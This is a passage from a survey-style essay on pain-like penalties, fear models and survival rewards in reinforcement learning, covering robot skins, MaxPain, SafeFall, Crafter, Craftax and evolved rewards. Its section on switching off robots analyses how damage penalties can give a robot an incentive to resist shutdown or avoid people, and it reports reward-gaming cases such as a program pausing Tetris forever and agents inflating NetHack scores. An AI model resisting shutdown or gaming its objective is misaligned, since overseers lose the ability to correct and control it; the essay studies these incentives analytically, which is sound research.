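In nearly all these experiments, the agent's difficulties come from the layout of the world or the contents of the food. Crafter's enemies are an exception, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* adds a partner whose needs affect the agent's own. None of the studies appears to have had a person take away an agent's food, block its path to food or try to stop the agent. They also don't appear to have trained the same body with different rewards for death, which would show how much of its caution comes from the homeostatic drive and how much from the prospect of losing future reward.

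## Robots that detect and avoid damage

An agent that is low on energy can replenish it, but few robots can repair damage to their bodies. To protect a robot's body, a designer therefore has to make the robot respond to harm early, ideally before anything breaks. The first step is nociception, the detection of actual or impending damage.

Suppose a robot arm touches a cup of boiling water. A reflex pulls the arm back when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A damage penalty lowers the arm's reward for the touch, so over many attempts the arm learns to reach around the cup. If the heat ruins a fingertip sensor, the robot can also store an injury state, a lasting record that changes its later behaviour, for instance by making it use another finger. Of these three mechanisms, only the penalty is itself a reward signal. The reflex works without reward, and the designer may or may not use the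 injury state to calculate reward.

### A reflex with four levels of pain

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, designed a reflex that depends on how harmful a contact is. They modelled a soft skin 20 millimetres thick, with three layers of artificial neurons. The deeper an object presses, the more neurons it activates, and each one alternates between firing and resting while the contact lasts. From these pulses the software works out the depth, speed and pressure of the contact, and how often it has recurred. The pressure signal determines the pain class:

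| Pain class | Contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | None or soft | Continue the task and correct for the push |
| Light | Light | Retreat smoothly, then return |
| Moderate | Strong | Retreat faster and farther, then return |
| Severe | Hard | Abandon the task and wait for help |

The other signals adjust the response. Deep or fast contact makes the arm push away harder, and repeated contact makes it stiffer.

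Kuehn and Haddadin tested the reflex on a KUKA industrial arm, with a commercial fingertip sensor instead of the modelled skin. The arm retreated when a person pressed the sensor with a finger. When the press was hard enough to count as severe pain, the arm only held up its own weight and could not resume its task without human help. After lightly touching a plastic cup of boiling water, the arm moved each joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds before starting to return.

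The arm does not learn from this, so if the cup is in the same place tomorrow, the arm will touch it again. The reflex responds to the most dangerous contact by stopping the arm, which protects the hardware but keeps the arm from doing its task.

### Skins that signal pain and injury

Recent electronic skins build the reflex into the hardware. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a skin that triggers a protective movement under intense or persistent pressure without waiting for the robot's central processor. It also detects where it has been cut or torn, so someone can replace the damaged piece. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis on the same skin, gives its resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. In tests described in New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn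 to feel physical harm?*, with forces ranging from light touches to potentially damaging ones, the skin responded within milliseconds and its signals stayed stable over repeated contacts. So far it covers only small areas.

Other groups have tested similar thresholds for pressure and heat. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a sensor for artificial limbs with separate channels for touch and pain. Its developers varied the strength, length, number and frequency of presses, and the pain channel crossed its threshold at 12.8 kilopascals. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a heat sensor that starts a robotic arm's motor once the sensor's voltage passes a set level. TUM Institute for Advanced Study's *Neuromorphic tactile intelligence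 in robotics and prosthetics* reports a humanoid that withdraws from harmful heat in graded movements. These tests show that the hardware can distinguish harmful from ordinary contact, but not that a robot with such a skin lasts longer.

Some devices also keep a record of harm. In *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor*, Xu, Cho and colleagues mimicked pain, signs of injury and healing with a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its electrical history. *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* likewise distinguishes damage from pain.

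If a designer uses an injury record to calculate reward, the timing of the penalty affects whether the robot can avoid some of it by switching off. A single penalty of 10 at the moment of injury has already been received, so switching off later does not reduce it. A penalty of 1 per step for as long as the injury lasts also adds up to 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but the robot can avoid the remaining penalties by switching off. A level reward for hunger creates the same incentive.

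### Learning to fear a catastrophe

A penalty works only if the agent keeps remembering what led to it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action, tends to forget catastrophes it has learned to avoid. The network learns from a store of past experiences, and new experiences gradually push the old catastrophes out. Its estimates then drift, and it makes the same mistake again. A larger penalty does not solve this, because new experiences still displace the penalized ones.

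Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. After each catastrophe, the software stores the states just before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It keeps the dangerous states permanently and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each. The DQN then moves its estimate for an action towards

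r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from the best action there. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 40, the penalty for moving into a state with an F of 0.25 is 10. Lipton and colleagues leave γ out of this formula but include it in their ordinary update rule.

Lipton and colleagues tested a fear model, which warns an agent of danger, in a game where a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies by walking off the edge. Ordinary DQNs learned to play well but later started walking off again, while every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. In a pole-balancing task, some agents detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the warning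 period to 20 moves.

In further tests on three Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three. It also reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as before, so a higher score does not prove that an agent has become more careful.

Lipton and colleagues proved that fear reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most λ times the fraction of time the best policy spends in danger. If λ is 40 and that fraction is 1%, the loss could be as much as 0.4. At 2.5%, the limit reaches 1, which is already the largest possible loss, so the result no longer provides a useful guarantee.

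Researchers are still developing fear-based rewards. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), for example, draws on studies of how people and animals acquire fears. A common alternative is to set a limit on expected damage and have the training software adjust the penalty until the agent stays within that limit.

### Learning what not to do

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, proposed learning about reward and punishment separately. Ordinary Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take the best available action on every later step. It therefore rates the edge of a cliff as safe as anywhere else, because the best action there is to step back. But an agent that is still learning sometimes acts at random, so standing at the edge is dangerous.

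Their algorithm, MaxPain, keeps one score for reward and another for pain. If p is the pain on the current step, the targets for the two scores are

reward score: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

pain score: p + γ max P(s′, a′)

The pain score is an estimate of the pain that would follow an action if the agent took the most painful action available from then on. If a fall causes a pain of 10 and γ is 0.9, a step to the edge has a pain score of 9, and the step before that has a score of 8.1. To choose an action, the agent scales and combines the reward and pain scores, with pain counting against the action. Elfwing and Seymour found that this made early exploration much safer in a grid world and a version of the mountain-car task with delays.

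Later versions use neural networks. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, write pain as a negative number and take the minimum, which has the same effect. They describe Deep MaxPain, which derives one policy from each score and combines the policies. A policy that avoids pain collects few painful experiences to learn from, so Wang and Uchibe store experiences in separate buffers for reward and punishment. They also replace the minimum with a smoother, adjustable version. In simulated mazes, a Turtlebot3 robot navigated better with two buffers than with one.

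Elfwing and Seymour treat pain as a control signal that teaches an agent what not to do. Some people object to calling this pain because a robot could use such a signal without feeling anything. Kuehn and Haddadin distinguish the emotional experience of pain from the nerve signals that may lead to it, and model only the signals, even though their title mentions teaching robots to "feel pain". New Atlas notes that the Hong Kong skin detects only mechanical stress, and that some researchers think robots need no pain-like signals at all. The objection to the word "pain" is right about the reflexes, where "severe pain" is a name for readings above a threshold. It does not affect Elfwing and Seymour's case for separate punishment learning, which rests on how well the agents behave.

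### When a penalty stops the robot working

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for each attempt at a task, whether or not it is damaged. Each attempt has a 20% chance of causing damage, which subtracts w from the reward. The average reward for an attempt is then 10 − 0.2w, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the robot stops trying when w is above 50. It would then get a perfect safety score on a test that measured only damage, even though it does no work.

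A careful method gives the penalty a useful range. Suppose the robot can also work slowly, for a reward of 6 and a 5% chance of damage:

| Penalty w | Work fast | Work slowly | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Work fast |
| 60 | −2 | 3 | 0 | Work slowly |
| 150 | −20 | −1.5 | 0 | Do nothing |

The robot works carefully when w is between about 27 and 120, but a penalty in that range can still be too large for an untrained robot. If an untrained robot damages itself in 60% of attempts even when it works slowly, its first attempts at w = 60 earn an average of 6 − 36 = −30. It may stop trying before it has practised enough to earn the 3 that a skilled robot would.

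In *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning considering reward and punishment"), Aotani reports that a standard method never learned a pushing task because it put too much emphasis on safety. A version that combined reward and punishment differently learned the task and was just as safe.

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues varied how much a separate fear system influenced a simulated agent. Of the fixed weights they compared in a grid world, 0.5 was the safest. At 0.9 the agent lost track of its goal, and it suffered more pain because each episode continued until it found the goal. Giving fear more weight when outcomes were uncertain balanced safety and efficiency better. The weight fell as the agent learned, but it settled at 0.42 because 10% of the agent's moves still went wrong at random. A similar model fitted people's choices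 and reaction times in a virtual-reality task with mild electric shocks.

### Learning to fall

Engineers can avoid this trade-off by applying the damage penalty only when a fall is already certain. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a humanoid a separate controller for falling, which takes over when a small network detects that the walking robot can no longer prevent a fall. At one setting, the network gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning and wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states. The falling controller has no influence on whether the robot walks, so its penalties cannot train the robot to stay still. Every training episode also has the same length, so the controller cannot reduce its penalties by ending one early.

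The controller's reward penalizes impact forces, excessive loads on the joints and jerky movement. It penalizes forces on the head and hands with a weight of 1,000, those on the shins and shoulders with a weight of 1, and those on the torso, thighs and elbows with a weight of 0.5. The robot learned to brace with its elbows, flip its hands upward, and sometimes twist its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

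In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons with the controller, compared with 4,036 for a robot that kept trying to walk and 3,138 for one that let its joints go slack. The rate of contact with protected parts such as the head and hands was 0.7%, compared with 99% and 56% for the other two. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the controller reduced the peak impulse by 22% compared with slack joints. The much larger reduction that Meng and colleagues report from simulation, 68% in force, is relative to a robot that kept trying to walk. The controller works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

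Copying how people fall has limits. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a person may sacrifice an arm to protect the head, whereas a commercial robot has to stop for repairs if any part breaks. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines learned falls with soft protectors. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way to fall, but a method based on imitating example movements taught the robot to land on its padded parts. The robot had no structural damage after repeated trials.

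### Switching off a robot that avoids damage

A damage penalty gives a robot a reason to protect its body, but not to stay switched on. Switching off a robot lying on a bench breaks nothing, so the robot receives no penalty. Once it has no work left, it gains nothing by staying on, and it does better switched off if staying on carries any risk of damage. A robot with work to do may still have a reason to resist being switched off, but that reason comes from the task reward.

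Switching off a standing humanoid robot can damage it, because it falls over when it loses power. The fall doesn't affect the robot's reward if the software stops calculating reward when the power goes, but if the software penalizes the impact, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off until it has lain down.

Lipton and colleagues' training procedure subtracts the full fear factor λ at every terminal state, whatever ended the episode. This makes little difference in games that end in death. But if a robot's software recorded a clean switch-off as a terminal state, the robot would receive the same penalty as for a catastrophe and would have an incentive to resist being switched off.

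A robot can also learn to avoid people. Suppose it is damaged 30% of the times someone handles it, perhaps because repairs are rough, and the damage penalty w is 20. Each handling then lowers its reward by 6 on average, so it does better to move away from an approaching hand if moving carries no penalty. It may not be able to tell a technician with a wrench from someone reaching for the off switch. The robot avoids people only to avoid damage. It would not resist a switch-off that it knew to be harmless, and if it could reach the switch, it might turn itself off before anyone touched it. In practice, it could still be as hard for people to switch off as a robot that valued staying on.

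A robot can also associate touch with pain signals without a reward. In *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, John, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) built components that let a robotic arm form this association and so trigger an escape reflex.

A fear model would overestimate the danger from people because it trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Suppose a robot has stored 100 dangerous states and 9,900 safe ones, and a person's hand appears in three of the dangerous states and seven of the safe ones. That is 3% of the dangerous states but only 0.07% of the safe ones, so an ideal fear model would output an F of about 0.98 for a hand, although the true risk is 30%. Gentle handling would correct this only slowly. Even if just one handling in a hundred led to damage, F would still be about 0.5.

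## Survival games with food, water and health meters

A robot can often avoid damage by keeping still, but a player in a survival game cannot stay alive that way, because its food and water run down whatever it does and it dies if it neglects them for long enough. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) gives this as one reason for building such a game, noting that players in earlier test environments could often survive by doing nothing.

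The meters also make these games hard. An agent digging for iron has to stop before its water runs out, remember where it last saw a lake, walk there, drink and come back. Most of these trips earn no reward, so the agent has to learn their value from rewards that come much later. Researchers mainly use the games to test planning, exploration and memory, and most of the evidence about how agents behave in danger is a by-product of those tests.

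### Crafter's meters and rewards

Hafner's game, Crafter, is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Each game takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 squares, and the agent sees only the nine by seven squares around it.

The player has four meters: health, food, water and rest (called energy in later versions). Food, water and rest fall over time, and the player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes, and sleeping. When any of these three reaches zero, the player starts losing health. The player regains health when it is not hungry, thirsty or tired. Zombies and skeletons also reduce health, and lava kills the player. The game ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

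The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in a game, which range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. Dying carries no further penalty. Four achievements involve a bodily need: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant and waking up. Each is rewarded only once per game, so a second drink earns nothing unless it protects the agent's health.

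### How much of the reward comes from health

Crafter's health reward is a drive-reduction reward with one homeostatic variable, health, and a set point of nine. Without discounting, the reward for regaining health therefore cancels the penalty for losing it. If an agent starts with the maximum of nine health points, its total health reward over a game is 0.1 × (final health − 9). This is 0 if it finishes at full health and −0.9 if it dies at zero health.

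A perfect game therefore earns 22, all from achievements. Health can only lower that total, and by at most 0.9, which is less than the value of one achievement. Health therefore accounts for about 4% of the possible variation.

Health has a small value in itself, while food, water and rest matter only because they affect health and keep the agent alive longer. Survival, too, matters only as a means to earn reward. An agent at full health with all 22 achievements can earn nothing more by staying alive, but one with three health points left could still earn 0.6 by recovering.

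These numbers also determine when an agent should die for an achievement. Suppose a diamond is within reach, but taking it means certain death from skeletons' arrows. The agent gains 1 for the diamond and loses at most 0.9 by dying, so it should take the diamond if it has nothing else left to collect, but not if it could expect to complete two more achievements soon by staying alive.

Hafner also trained agents without any of these rewards. Agents trained with two algorithms that seek out new experiences drank water in about half of their games, compared with 9% for an agent that acted at random. Drinking keeps an agent alive to explore, so water would have instrumental value for these agents, but they may also have drunk because drinking was new to them.

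### Walking into lava

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent for 10 billion steps on a faster remake of Crafter and then recorded 10,000 of its games. The agent reliably completed most of the achievements, but half of its games lasted 632 steps or fewer, and only five reached the 10,000-step limit. In 69% of the games, it died by walking into lava.

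In the remake, lava ends the game without first reducing the player's health, so the agent loses no reward. Starving from full health subtracts 0.9. Staying alive also lowers the expected return, because the agent will sometimes lose health and only recover it later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a health point lost now and recovered 25 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁵, or about −0.02. An agent with no other rewards left to collect therefore gets the highest return by ending the game in lava.

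The timing of these deaths fits this explanation. Just before the agent entered lava, its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, while its health was still full in 57.2%. Some of the deaths may have been accidents, since lava lies in the same mountains as the ores, but accidents should also have happened often when the agent was well fed.

The agent also walked into lava in 64% of the games in which it never found a diamond, although finding one would still have earned it a reward of 1. Discounting may explain much of this. A diamond 300 steps away is worth 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, which is half as much as a health point, and the agent could not be sure of finding one.

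The agent had learned that food and water matter. Naderi and colleagues altered one feature of a game state at a time and checked how the agent's estimate of its future reward changed. In 82% of the states they tested, visible water raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and low on health. The result for food was similar.

Naderi and colleagues describe states with a negative estimate as "depressed" and compare the agent to people who have lost their sense of meaning, but the reward function is enough to explain the behaviour. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not kill itself in this way, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often than the first. Each agent was trained only once, but the difference is what we would expect from the reward function.

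The penalty applied to every death but not to running out of time, so it gave the agent a reason to avoid dying but not to prolong the game for its own sake. As with an alive bonus, any reason for the agent to resist being switched off would depend on how the software recorded the shutdown.

Hafner's original game should give an agent less reason to walk into lava, because he lists lava among the ways that health reaches zero. Walking in at full health should then reduce its reward by 0.9, the same as starving.

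### What four other games reward

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) extends Crafter with eight more floors of dungeons, new monsters, magic and a final boss. It also includes a plain remake of Crafter called Craftax-Classic, which Naderi and colleagues later used. In *Neural MMO* (2019), many agents share one map and compete for food. In *Avalon* (2022), the player has a single energy meter, which rises only when the player eats and drops when predators attack the player or the player falls too far. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) adapts a dungeon game from 1987 in which players can starve, and offers several tasks with different rewards.

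| Game | What earns reward | What the agent loses by dying | Does eating earn reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 each, and 0.1 per health point recovered | 0.1 per health point lost, and later rewards | Only as a first-time achievement |
| Neural MMO (2019) | 1 for every step alive | Later rewards | No, but hunger kills |
| Avalon | Any rise in energy, with falls counting against it | The energy it had left, and later rewards | Yes, every time |
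| NetHack, main task | Any rise in the game's score | Later rewards | No, but hunger kills |

Survival is an end in itself only in the 2019 version of Neural MMO, where the reward is simply a bonus for staying alive. In Craftax, losing nine health points lowers the reward by 0.9 out of a possible 226, so health contributes even less to the reward than in Crafter. An achievement in the top category earns as much reward as 80 health points.

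Avalon's reward does not quite match the player's goal of surviving as long as possible. Over an episode, the changes in energy add up to final energy minus starting energy. An agent that starts with 10 units and eventually dies has a total of −10, whether it lasted 50 steps or 5,000. Discounting gives it a reason to die later, as in the pole-balancing task. The time limit gives it another, since an agent still alive at the end keeps its remaining energy.

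In the first version of Neural MMO, survival time was the whole objective. By *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), agents scored points by completing more tasks than their 118 or so rivals, and foraging had become mainly a means to that end. How quickly agents starve also varies between versions. In *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), agents start with 10 units each of food, water and health and lose one unit of food and one of water per step, so an agent that finds neither runs out of both in ten steps.

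*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) uses the same game as a test with a homeostatic reward. Agents earn reward whenever the lower of their food and water stocks rises, and lose nothing when it falls. The researchers also removed death by starvation so that every game would last equally long. An agent whose lower stock falls from 10 to 5 and returns to 10 earns 5 each time, which gives it an incentive to drain and refill its stocks, just as the robot rewarded for every unit of charge had an incentive to drain and refill its battery.

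In NetHack, food matters because an agent that starves stops scoring. To eat, the agent must choose the "eat" action and then press the key for an item in its pack. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) notes that researchers often leave those keys out of the available actions, so an agent can starve while carrying food. A death from hunger may therefore reflect the controls more than what the agent has learned to value. The paper works around the missing keys by choosing one of the available items at random whenever the agent chooses to eat.

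NetHack's score is also a poor guide to winning. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score fairly low. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that raised the score but neglected winning, which the score was supposed to encourage. A separate NetHack task rewards eating directly, with a reward equal to the increase in the agent's nutrition.

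### Shelters, plantations and avoided fights

Crafter becomes more dangerous at night, when more zombies appear and the agent sees less. Hafner trained an agent called DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, and it learned to hide in caves, sometimes digging its own and closing the entrance with stones. It also blocked skeletons' arrows with stones and dug through walls to attack the skeletons from the side. Hafner gives no figures for how often it did these things. Success rates for the waking-up achievement can't replace those figures, because an agent acting at random earns it in 94% of games.

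The player cannot carry food, so farming is the closest thing to hoarding. DreamerV2 sometimes planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit. A sapling may take hundreds of steps to ripen, and even human experts ate a plant in only 8% of their games.

The clearest example of agents avoiding a fight comes from the development of Craftax. Matthews and colleagues at first gave every achievement a reward of 1. Monsters usually killed the agents soon after they entered the dungeons, so the agents learned to stay out. Raising the rewards for harder achievements to as much as 8 was enough to get the better agents to enter the dungeons regularly. These agents then defeated fewer zombies, which live only on the surface and are worth little reward.

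A more direct test would vary the danger while keeping the rewards fixed. The version of Crafter in *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) has a setting that can remove zombies or double their target number, which would make this comparison easy.

### The program that paused Tetris

In most video games, unlike Crafter, players can avoid losing by pausing. The computer scientist Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, wrote a program that found this strategy in Tetris. The program played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, after analysing a short recording of a person playing. It read only the console's 2,048 bytes of working memory, not the picture or sound.

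Murphy assumed that winning means making certain numbers go up, such as the score or the level. The program searched the recording for groups of bytes that tended to rise, and gave more weight to those that rose most from start to finish. To play, it simulated 40 possible sequences of button presses, looking up to 13 seconds ahead. It chose the button presses for the next ten frames by how much these numbers would rise afterwards, then repeated the process.

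The agent played Tetris badly, dropping pieces almost anywhere, probably because each one earned a few points immediately, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed. It could do this because the person in the recording had pressed the start button to get through the menus, and the same button pauses the game.

The program's objective did not include survival. It compared the numbers in memory before and after a sequence of moves, and did not penalize waiting. Murphy suggests, about another game, that pausing probably registers as modest progress because counters such as the position in the music keep advancing. The same reasoning would apply to Tetris. With the screen nearly full, every sequence that resumed play led to defeat within the time the program could look ahead. The program faced the same choice every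 ten frames, so it stayed paused.

Two other observations support this account. While Murphy was developing the program, the sequences it simulated sometimes all ended up with no button presses, because the counters rose anyway. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames until its random search found a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the search found no such sequence.

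A small penalty for each paused frame might have ended the stalemate, but only by making it better to lose than to stay paused. Crafter's meters penalize inaction in a similar way, because an agent that does nothing gets hungry.

### Current scores and remaining dangers

Hafner's Crafter score averages the success rates for the 22 achievements, giving heavy weight to rare successes on hard ones. Five human experts scored 50.5%. In 2021, the best agent scored 10% after a million steps of training.

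Trained agents have now outperformed the human experts. The agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) scored 58.1% after 10 million steps, although it collected a diamond in only 0.5% of games and ate a plant in 0.1%. The expert policy in *CrafterDojo* (2025) beat the human expert on all 22 achievements.

After 100 billion training steps, Naderi and colleagues' agent collected a diamond in 41.7% of games, ate a plant in 52.8%, and completed every other achievement in more than 90%. These rates give a score of about 92% under Hafner's formula. The score is approximate because the success rates are all multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from only about 36 games. The agent also had an easier task than in the original benchmark, because it received a list of what was around it and did not have to interpret images.

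Craftax is much harder. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent earns 18% of the maximum reward, about 41 of 226 points. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), trained agents have reached only the first four of the game's nine floors.

Small language models do worse at Crafter than agents trained specifically to play it. In *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026), practice raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on new maps from 7.19 to 8.40 achievements per game. *ZeroHero* (2026) reports 8.96 for a language agent about a hundredth the size, which learned the game from scratch by imitating expert play.

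Researchers have tested the largest language models in newer survival games. In *ASIWorld* (2026), 11 of 14 agents kept their bodily needs within limits for at least 85% of a season, but only four got past the first floor of the combat challenge. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the fifth. Meeting regular, predictable needs seems to be the easier part of survival for these models.

Speed is another difficulty. *LiveCraft* (2026) tested models that play from the screen, both in real time and in what appears to be a turn-based mode, where the game waits for each move. These are their results on eight survival stages:

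| Model | Score, real time | Deaths, real time | Score, turn-based | Deaths, turn-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 8.6 | 38.4 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 2.9 | 15.8 | 0.8 |

None of the models solved a stage in either mode. All four died far less often when the game waited for them, which suggests that slow reactions caused many of the real-time deaths. DeepSeek's model went from 27 deaths to fewer than one, but its score fell. GPT-6 Astra had the fewest deaths in real time and the lowest score, partly because it took fewer than half as many turns as the others. A low death count in these games can mean that an agent is good at avoiding danger or that it did very little.

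## Reward functions evolved under selection for survival

Designers of survival games choose what to reward, but they can instead leave that choice to selection. They give each agent in a population a slightly different reward function, then copy the reward functions of the agents that survive, with small changes. After many generations, the remaining reward functions are those whose agents tended to survive.

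A reward function evolved under selection for survival does not have to reward survival itself. Suppose one robot earns reward for each battery it picks up and another for each minute it stays on. The robot rewarded for time gets the same reward whatever it does until its power runs out, so it may learn too late that it needs batteries. The robot rewarded for batteries starts learning as soon as it picks one up, so selection keeps that robot.

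Selection also provides much less information than reward. Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and evolution* contrasts a single value for a whole life with feedback that arrives throughout it. An evolved reward can supply this ongoing feedback. For example, an agent whose reward drops whenever a predator comes near can learn to keep away before one catches it.

### Ackley and Littman's artificial world

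In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulated world of plants, trees, walls, carnivores and creatures that had to find food and avoid being eaten. They published no code and few of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, built a new version that others can run.

Each creature has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses, including its own health and energy, into a single number that rates how good its situation is. The creature inherits this network, which never changes during its life. The action network determines where the creature moves, and its inherited starting weights change as the creature learns.

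The reward for a step is the change in evaluation:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

Suppose the evaluation network gives 0.4 for open ground and 0.7 for standing next to a plant. A step towards the plant then gives a reward of 0.3, and the creature becomes more likely to repeat it. A creature that inherited the opposite values would learn to avoid plants and starve. Like a drive-reduction reward, this reward is the change in a value from one step to the next, but here evolution sets how good or bad each situation is rated.

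In the new version, a creature dies when its health or energy reaches zero, and it needs at least 60 of a possible 100 energy units to reproduce. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe the creature's aim as collecting a fixed reward for every step it stays alive, but their learning rule contains no such reward, so only selection favours long lives.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, though they gave no measure of how much the results varied. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping at 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive:

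| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed weights, no learning or evolution | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow few generations. According to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, successful individuals in the original world lived for 25,000 steps, and Ackley and Littman reported some effects of evolution only after more than three million steps. In the new version, the form of the networks mattered more than evolution. Creatures that used short lists of rules instead of networks lasted 1,149 steps on average with learning alone.

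The evaluation network became less important over the generations in Ackley and Littman's long runs. At first, creatures had to learn to approach plants, guided by their evaluations. Later generations inherited action networks that made them approach plants from birth, which spared them the time and risk of learning. Biologists call this replacement of learned behaviour by inborn behaviour the Baldwin effect.

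Inborn skill also protected bad evaluation networks from selection. Suppose a creature's evaluation rises near carnivores, which rewards it for approaching them, but its action network makes it flee them from birth. It survives and passes on both networks. The fault becomes dangerous only if the creature has to learn about carnivores again.

### Searching for the best reward

A designer can also carry out the selection directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal-reward problem, which starts with a learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. The designer tries many reward functions and keeps the one whose learner gets the highest average fitness:

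r* = the reward function r that maximises the average of F(lifetime of a learner trained on r)

The agent never observes F. If the candidate rewards include one equal to fitness, the best candidate does at least as well as that one and may do better.

In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps it from being hungry for one step. Drinking keeps it from being thirsty for a random time, ten steps on average, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty.

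Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each with four values, one for every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04 per step, while the fitness function has no such penalty. A drink spares the agent about 0.4 in penalties over the next ten steps, a little less than it gains from a meal. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. With some of the other reward functions, the agent was thirsty less often but spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

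The agent values avoiding thirst as an end in itself, even though water is only a means to fitness. The experiment does not show that agents would come to value survival in the same way, because these agents cannot die and their fitness depends only on eating.

### Why limited learners need a different reward

Sutton and Barto warn designers not to reward the means to a goal, but the thirst penalty rewards drinking, which is a means to eating. The penalty helps because the learner is limited. An agent rewarded only for eating gets nothing for its first drink. It has to cross the grid and eat before it has any evidence that drinking was useful, and that evidence then spreads slowly back through its estimates. With a thirst penalty, drinking is worthwhile immediately. Some penalties could keep the agent at the water, but the designer rules these out by judging each reward by the fitness it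 produces.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) added a foraging experiment in which the difference was much larger. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which is visible only once the bird reaches it. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a model that ignores where it has recently been, so it expects to find worms where it found them before.

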